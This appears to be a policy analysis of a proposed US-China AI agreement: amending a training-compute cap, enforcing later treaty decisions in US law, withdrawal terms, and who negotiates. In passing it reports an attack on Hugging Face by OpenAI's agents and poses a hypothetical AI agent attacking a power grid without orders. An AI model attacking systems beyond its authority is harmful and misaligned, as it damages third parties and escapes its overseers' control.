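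The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals subject to declarations and inspections. If the executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the full conference decides. The first changes came after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The members added such agents to the schedules in November 2019, and the additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap would weaken almost twelvefold during a delay that long.

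The delay was less of a problem for chemical inspectors, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, listed or not. An AI treaty could also pair its cap with a general ban on the kind of model the cap is meant to prevent. But a company can check whether a training run exceeds 3e26 operations much more easily than it can predict whether the resulting model will be too dangerous.

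Two countries can use a simpler method. Under New START, a joint commission could change the technical protocol and its annexes without a new ratification, as long as the changes did not affect either country's substantive rights or obligations. Such a commission could make limited revisions to the method for counting operations in clause (c), but it could not cut the cap tenfold, because that would change the countries' substantive obligations.

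Scher and colleagues would allow much faster changes. The head of a new technical body could change the training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first include only the United States and China, and either could veto the change. This process would work well for a sudden discovery. For ordinary progress, though, the veto favours whichever government wants looser limits, because a deadlock keeps the old limits in place while more efficient training lets developers build more capable models within them.

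One remedy is to write a schedule of reductions into the treaty. The cap might halve every year unless both governments agreed to hold it steady, so a deadlock would tighten the limit. The parties could still set the wrong rate, and a cap that fell for too long would eventually restrict universities and small firms. A schedule of two or three years, followed by a compulsory review, would limit both problems.

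### When later decisions are not American law

Even if the treaty's members validly lower the cap, an American court may not enforce the new number. A dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide shows why. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses that the protocol's members agreed were critical. In March 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, of which up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and the rest from existing stocks.

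The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full amount of new production, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. The members had also agreed that countries should permit new production only if stocks were insufficient, and the evidence suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the whole year's allowance.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the EPA. Judge Randolph (2006) held that the members' later decisions were not law that a federal court could enforce. He reasoned that otherwise Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. Similarly, he wrote, nobody would think American law had changed if the members of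 a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour.

He also found that the Protocol did not include the conditions that the NRDC wanted to enforce. The members had promised only to agree on exemptions later, and he called this an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce. An AI treaty in which the parties promised only to "set and review appropriate compute limits" would have the same weakness.

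The ruling is narrow. Both sides accepted that the decisions were not adjustments, which Congress had expressly included in the Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". A case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), describes the constitutional remarks as dicta, comments that do not bind later courts. But *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an Opinio Juris blog post published a week after the ruling, argued that the case had implications well beyond the ozone treaty and questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments.

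To make later changes to clause (c) enforceable, Congress could write an implementing law that:

- sets the first cap, such as 3e26 operations, in the statute itself;
- defines the agreement to include later adjustments of the cap under a named article;
- states what the cap should prevent and allows adjustments only within a range, perhaps from 1e25 to 1e27;
- requires an American regulator to issue each new figure as a domestic rule within 60 days.

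The regulator's role best protects against a constitutional challenge, because an American agency would then make the rule under instructions from Congress. But the agency could also delay or refuse, which would put the United States in breach. Congress may want even more control. When it wrote the methyl bromide ban into law, it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter.

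The negotiators' mandate should require matching wording in the treaty. The treaty needs to state the initial limit, how it can be changed and the permitted range, and it should say that the parties "shall" apply an adjustment. The 2004 decision said only that countries "should" ensure the conditions were met. Except in emergencies, the treaty should also allow enough time to put the domestic rule in place.

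By these standards, the revision article proposed by Scher and colleagues goes too far, because it would let the executive council amend even the main text by consensus, without ratification by the other members. An American official would sit on the council, but the Senate and the House would have no vote. Congress could approve emergency changes to the cap in advance, within a range, but it is much less likely to let a council amend the treaty itself.

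### Who can take a country out

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests".

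American presidents have used treaty withdrawal clauses without a vote in Congress. In December 2001 President Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which prevented it from building a national missile defence. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave notice under the INF Treaty, citing Russian violations. Sixteen days after the treaty ended that August, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

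Congress tried to slow the next exit, from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving the other members notice of withdrawal. The administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and Justice Department lawyers argued that the law unconstitutionally restricted the president. The United States left the treaty that November.

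The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. Supporters of presidential power point to the president's control of diplomacy and to long practice. Opponents find it odd that one person can undo what two thirds of the Senate had to approve, especially since treaties are part of federal law. The Supreme Court avoided the question in 1979, when senators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. It ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Since 2023 a statute has barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar rule for clauses (c) and (d) would make leaving politically harder, but China could not be sure that a court would enforce it.

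Other governments have clearer rules. China's 1990 treaty law broadly applies the same procedures to leaving a treaty as to making one. British ministers can withdraw the UK from most treaties without a vote in Parliament. But in 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that they needed an act of Parliament to begin leaving the EU, because leaving would remove rights under domestic law.

### Leaving an AI agreement

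An AI agreement should require enough notice of withdrawal for the remaining parties to respond, without making notice so burdensome that a government would rather cheat. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Members might need to leave quickly to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up. Only about a quarter of the treaties in a sample of 86 had a shorter notice period.

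Four months' notice of withdrawal is probably too short for a treaty between rivals. The departing country could use the time to assemble chips and prepare its code. With 100,000 chips, it could then complete a run of 3e26 operations in 35 days, giving the other side only about five months' warning. Six months, the notice period in the three treaties that Washington left, would be a safer minimum. The agreement could also let either party suspend the cap if there is evidence of a large training run in a country outside the agreement. Inspections would continue during the suspension, so each party could respond while still monitoring the other.

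Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or disable them under supervision. If it later worked towards superintelligence, other countries could sabotage or attack its facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond any precedent they could readily find. None of the three American exits involved surrendering equipment, and it is hard to imagine a president giving Nvidia's chips to a council that included China. A country facing such terms might break the agreement in secret instead. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. This would be easier to enforce than a promise to surrender the chips, but it would expose both countries to blackmail or a technical mistake.

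The agreement may also end without anyone leaving. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the cap. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This arrangement allows for the fact that nobody can yet define safe enough AI development precisely. But if efficiency improved threefold a year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of 243 times as much training by the end of the term, even if the organisation had not relaxed it. A government that wanted the limits to end would also need only to refuse the extension. New START ended in much this way, without a formal withdrawal.

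Congress should also decide what happens to the domestic cap if the agreement ends. Withdrawing from a treaty does not repeal a statute, so American laboratories could remain bound after China was free. If the law lifted the cap automatically on withdrawal, the president could release them without Congress's approval. Congress could instead keep the cap for a fixed period after withdrawal, perhaps a year, unless it voted to lift the cap sooner. This would give China some protection against a sudden American exit, and Congress would probably agree to the delay only if China offered an equivalent one.

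## Who needs to be at the table, and who has been so far?

By December 2026 the United States and China had talked about AI several times, but neither government had announced negotiations on a training cap or inspections. They had discussed subjects closer to clauses (a) and (b), which cover incident notices and the exchange of testing methods. Diplomats and White House staff led the first talks, in 2024. The two countries' senior trade negotiators now lead them, and public accounts seldom mention anyone who tests models or commands military forces.

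### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to the Asia Society, a senior director of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. China's foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania, so neither government put its arms control officials in charge. The two sides signed nothing and published separate accounts. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

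The Geneva channel ended when Donald Trump returned to office. The Asia Society says this was mainly because the channel was staffed by generalists who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. That may be part of the reason, but new presidents often drop their predecessors' initiatives, and the channel might have ended even if engineers had staffed it.

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, though the leaders signed no joint text. The commitment required little change from the United States, whose stated policy since 2022 had been to keep a human role in such decisions. In July 2026, the Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was also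 unusually easy to carry out, because very few people can order a nuclear strike and neither leader needed a regulator or a laboratory to keep the promise.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced a new government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement by July. As late as September, news reports conflicted over whether the talks would take place, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank.

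Chinese and American officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, as part of a meeting on trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The state news agency's report, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence at the end and names no diplomat, military officer or model tester.

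Trump and Xi met in Washington for a three-day summit. Trump had written beforehand that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks, set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

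Each government again published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
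| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term missing from the Chinese passage. This does no harm while they are only talking, but in a binding agreement, a laboratory's lawyers could ask whether "super intelligence" covered all AI models or only those more capable than people.

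Neither government explained when to use the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The channel was therefore at roughly the stage of an opening mandate, since both leaders wanted a channel but officials still had to write its rules.

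### Shenzhen, and the next meeting in Miami

Bessent described the agenda for the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that he was acting at Trump's direction.

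Bessent planned to meet He Lifeng again in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were attending a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), their talks concerned safety protocols, testing standards and the emergency channel, and had so far produced few tangible results. Chinese officials would not tell the newspaper whether they expected progress.

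The presidents met on 19 November. In the Chinese account, published by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate better against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not connect AI with weapons or military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two presidents.

Bessent gave a different account the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day. He had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

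The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States was cutting back the G20's own agenda and treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. A sensible aim for Miami would be something modest, such as a written version of the Shenzhen understanding or a one-page definition of an AI incident.

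### Why the Treasury secretary leads

Bessent leads the talks mainly because they grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had already put him in charge of. The Asia Society adds that he has a long-standing interest in AI. The arrangement has advantages. Bessent is close to the president, so the Chinese can assume he knows what Trump will accept. He also deals regularly with He Lifeng, a member of the Politburo, and could offer tariff cuts in return for a concession on AI.

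Bessent's department, the Treasury, lacks almost everything else the talks need. It does not test models, control chip exports or command forces, and the State Department has the main responsibility for treaties. His small staff must coordinate with the agencies that do this work. The R Street Institute objects that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". It fears that finance officials will want firm commitments and measurable results to announce at a summit. That has not happened so far, as the two governments have announced a channel without saying what it is for. The objection would be stronger if the Treasury began to draft clause (c) without engineers.

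Bessent also has to reconcile cooperation on safety with competition over chips. On 16 November, hours before he left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule he had wanted for months. It restricts access to advanced American chips through data centres outside China. Operators serving customers in China and three other countries must identify who will use the chips, and sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

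American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that China would certainly raise them anyway, because they are the main obstacle to its progress in AI. Even if Bessent's mandate excludes relief from these controls, which is what China wants most, he can still get an agreement on incident notices, which help both sides. It would be much harder to persuade China to accept clause (c) without offering anything on chips.

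The Commerce Department, which controls those chips, has publicly disagreed with Bessent over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities accuse of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it did so. Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted for months to put the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured a softer approach to chip controls.

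Trump did not take sides at first. He told reporters that one of the two men wanted friendly relations with Beijing and the other a "blow-up", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. He ruled out firing Lutnick. After Shenzhen, Bessent played down the disagreement and said all the officials were following the president's instructions. But Congress had become interested, and Lutnick had agreed to testify to a Senate committee on 10 December, according to a CBS report cited in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

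This matters for the AI talks because Lutnick's department also contains CAISI. If Bessent agrees to exchange testing methods, Lutnick's staff will have to do most of the exchanging. Chinese negotiators could also hold out for better terms if they think Lutnick might persuade Trump to relax the chip rules.

In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton's part in the talks with China is unclear. The Los Angeles Times account of the preparations for Shenzhen discusses Bessent, Lutnick, Greer and the secretary of state, but not Clayton. The Asia Society had suggested that Trump fill the vacant post of White House AI adviser with someone who could work across the agencies and with industry. Clayton, a lawyer who once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, could perhaps do this. He could certainly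 help Bessent get answers from the intelligence agencies. But Chinese officials may speak less freely about an AI accident in front of the head of American intelligence, and he has no authority over CAISI or the armed forces.

### Who must obey the Shenzhen understanding?

The promise on military AI is a useful test of the whole chain of authority because the two leaders apparently made it themselves. It fails early because its wording is unclear, as Bessent described it in three ways with different meanings in the same interview. The table applies each description to three hypothetical cases.

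| Case | Humans "always involved in any military decisions" | No autonomy "for major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Forbidden, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Drones choose their own targets after a general orders an attack | Forbidden on a strict reading | Unclear | Allowed |
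| An AI agent attacks a foreign power grid without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden if the attack is major | Forbidden if the attack is major |

The first version would change how modern navies defend their ships, while the third would permit nearly everything armed forces now do or plan to do. VOA found no written statement of the promise, so there is no official text showing which version Trump and Xi meant.

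A spoken promise can bind a state under treaty law, and Article 3 of the Vienna Convention preserves the legal force of unwritten agreements. If Trump and Xi both intended a legal obligation, their understanding would bind the United States and China as states, but there is little sign that they did. In the Eastern Greenland case, a foreign minister gave a definite answer to a definite request and wrote it down. Here the main evidence is a television interview with the US treasury secretary, whose office alone does not give him the power to commit the country, and the Chinese account does not confirm what he said. The understanding is best treated as a political commitment, which either leader or his successor may drop.

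Congress may never receive a text, because the reporting law has no express rule for spoken political commitments.

Trump would have to instruct the defense secretary before the promise changed anything in the American armed forces, and Xi would have to act through the Central Military Commission. The Pentagon might answer that it already complies. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. That plan is compatible with the third version of the promise, but perhaps not with the first.

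Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He supports the understanding but thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's advice unless the limits are clear. He also wants governments to identify specific scenarios in which an AI error could start or prolong a war. Military officers would have to do much of that work, so they need to be in the talks.

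A statute would last longer than a spoken promise. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement in the US armed forces, but Congress had not passed either by late November. Such a law would bind the Pentagon even if China broke the understanding.

### Those who can test and those who can decide

The Asia Society gives the fullest explanation of why meetings between leaders have produced so little. Its July 2026 analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with the power to act on the results. It divides the work into five functions: testing models, reviewing national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and making political decisions. No agency in either country combines all five.

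On the American side, CAISI knows the most about testing, but it cannot stop a release and is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Office of the National Cyber Director has tried to take the lead on frontier models, although its expertise is in defending networks. The State Department's arms control bureau would be the natural choice to handle an agreement on military AI, but the think tank doubts that an arms control framework would suit rules on testing and releasing commercial products.

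In China, several bodies regulate or research AI, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. A safety framework that a national standards committee revised in September 2025 is the nearest thing to an official list of those risks. It covers misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control, so the two sides could use it as a starting point for clause (b). The think tank also suggests watching whether China sends Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher who heads an institute in Beijing, as a sign of how seriously it takes the technical side.

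Even technical talks can arouse suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it. American officials may hear this as a request for American technology. Chinese officials may see close cooperation between US agencies and laboratories as evidence that the laboratories work for the American security services.

The think tank predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and lead to several limited arrangements, not a single treaty. It argues that without agencies to do the work, an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Events since July fit this argument well. Trump and Xi endorsed an incident channel in September, but by late November nobody had publicly said what counts as an incident.

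But a lack of political will would produce the same result. Trump did not want to take the subject further, and VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, and claims only that weak institutions stop cooperation even when leaders want it. A clear order from both presidents to define an incident within, say, 60 days would test that claim. If officials still failed, the bureaucratic explanation would look much stronger.

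In 2015 the United States and Iran narrowed a similar gap by sending Ernest Moniz and Ali Akbar Salehi, who were both experts and senior officials. No one in Washington or Beijing holds an equivalent post for AI. This probably matters more for some clauses than for others. It is a serious obstacle to clause (b), which is an exchange of expertise. For clause (c), a small team could define training compute for Bessent and He, and the harder problem would be whether their leaders wanted a cap.

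### Talks that sign nothing, and talks about losing control

Some Americans would be content if the talks never led to an agreement. The R Street Institute argues that formal limits between great powers tend to hurt the side that keeps them. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. When Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, R Street says, the other navies had spent years planning around limits their rival no longer accepted. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union joined while secretly building a huge weapons programme. R Street recommends steady contact, a crisis channel and shared ideas about military AI, but nothing that could become an enforceable limit.

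Neither example is quite as strong as R Street suggests. The treaty and Congress both held the US Navy back, since Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaty allowed. The Convention had no inspections, so it shows the danger of an unverified ban but is weaker evidence about a limit that inspectors could check.

The Center for American Progress also did not expect a treaty soon, but it wanted the September talks to cover a harder subject, the risk that people lose control of advanced models. It proposed that the two countries start discussing how to slow development if necessary. More than 1,300 AI company employees had called for international efforts to do this. The think tank argued that each side could take part out of self-interest, without trusting the other. China's Communist Party fears anything that could cause nationwide chaos, and it probably sees a hurried American lab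 as the most likely source of an uncontrollable model. The Los Angeles Times similarly says Beijing blames lightly regulated American companies for the danger.

The think tank suggested opening with an American briefing on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, followed by Chinese questions. It then listed five results to aim for:

- an emergency channel;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development;
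- a working group with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish research on controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

The Washington summit produced the first in principle and part of the third. The governments published separate statements instead of a joint one. Their passages on the new dialogue contain neither a definition nor a promise about research.

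The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a commentary by China's state broadcaster, which said the talks should separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. It also said the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress saw an opening in this but warned against reading too much into one post. Bessent had made the obvious objection on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may be right, but he could find out by asking China, and asking would not commit American laboratories to anything.

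The two think tanks disagree less about the next meeting than about where it should lead. R Street is right that the governments don't need to sign anything binding yet, because they can carry out clauses (a) and (b) as political commitments. But leaving loss of control off the agenda would waste the meetings. The Hugging Face attack is the kind of incident the new channel should cover, and the two sides can hardly agree on when to send a notice without discussing it. If they later want a cap, a shared definition of the danger would also help them explain to their legislatures what the cap is for.

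### A place for the laboratories

The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. The Asia Society therefore thinks that any agreement will need a way to get advice from the laboratories. The Center for American Progress would include companies and independent safety groups in its proposed working group. It also cites Reuters reporting that the Trump administration went further before the September talks and raised the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

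Making the companies negotiators would probably be a mistake. They cannot commit a government or promise inspectors a right of entry. Each also has an interest in a rule that suits its own products, such as a cap set just above its next model. Chinese companies could hardly take a position against their government with state officials in the room, so an American executive negotiating with one might in effect be negotiating with the Chinese government. But if companies are kept out altogether, officials could agree on a definition of a training run that engineers can easily get around.

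Executives have already been close to the talks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the Beijing and Washington summits. There is no public evidence that he negotiated anything, but Nvidia sells the chips that China most wants. A government should know an adviser's commercial and personal interests before letting him near a negotiation.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The Council's rules let it invite people it considers competent to supply information. These guests do not vote, and diplomats decide how to act on the information. Governments could involve laboratories in the US-China talks in much the same way, asking them for information and leaving the decisions to diplomats.

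Engineers would be better to send than chief executives, and they should come from several companies so that no single firm's view prevails. They could take part directly when the two sides compare testing methods. For the cap, they could answer written questions beforehand and check the draft definitions, but leave while the delegation discusses its fallback figure. The government should choose them for what they know. If past work at one company can end a CAISI director's job in four days, advisers will notice that some opinions are riskier to express than others.

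### A seat for each clause

People should take part in negotiating a clause if they would have to carry it out or if they know something the delegation would otherwise get wrong. Those who can only accept or reject the result can wait for a draft, but negotiators should ask them early what they would refuse. The table is based on the assumption that (a) and (b) would be political commitments and that (c) and (d) would require a binding agreement.

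| Clause | In the room for the United States | In the room for China | Role of companies | Needed only for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Notice of incidents | Bessent's team or the State Department; cyber defence officials; officers from the NSA and Cyber Command | He Lifeng's team or the foreign ministry; the internet regulator; an officer sent by the Central Military Commission | Explain what they can detect and how fast | Both presidents; the legislatures if companies must report |
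| (b) Exchange of testing methods | CAISI; a nuclear security official who can say what is secret | Testers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or a similar body; the internet regulator | Engineers take part as advisers | The US commerce secretary; China's State Council |
| (c) Cap on training compute | State Department lawyers; the Commerce Department's export control staff; the Defense Department; engineers who work for the government | The foreign ministry; the planning commission; the industry ministry; an officer sent by the Central Military Commission | Give evidence beforehand and check definitions | Both houses of Congress; the Communist Party leadership and the legislature's Standing Committee |
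| (d) Inspection of data centres | The same officials as for (c); Energy Department staff who know nuclear inspections; the intelligence agencies | The same officials as for (c); the state security ministry | Data-centre operators advise and host trial inspections | The same bodies as for (c); any third country whose data centres the agreement covers |
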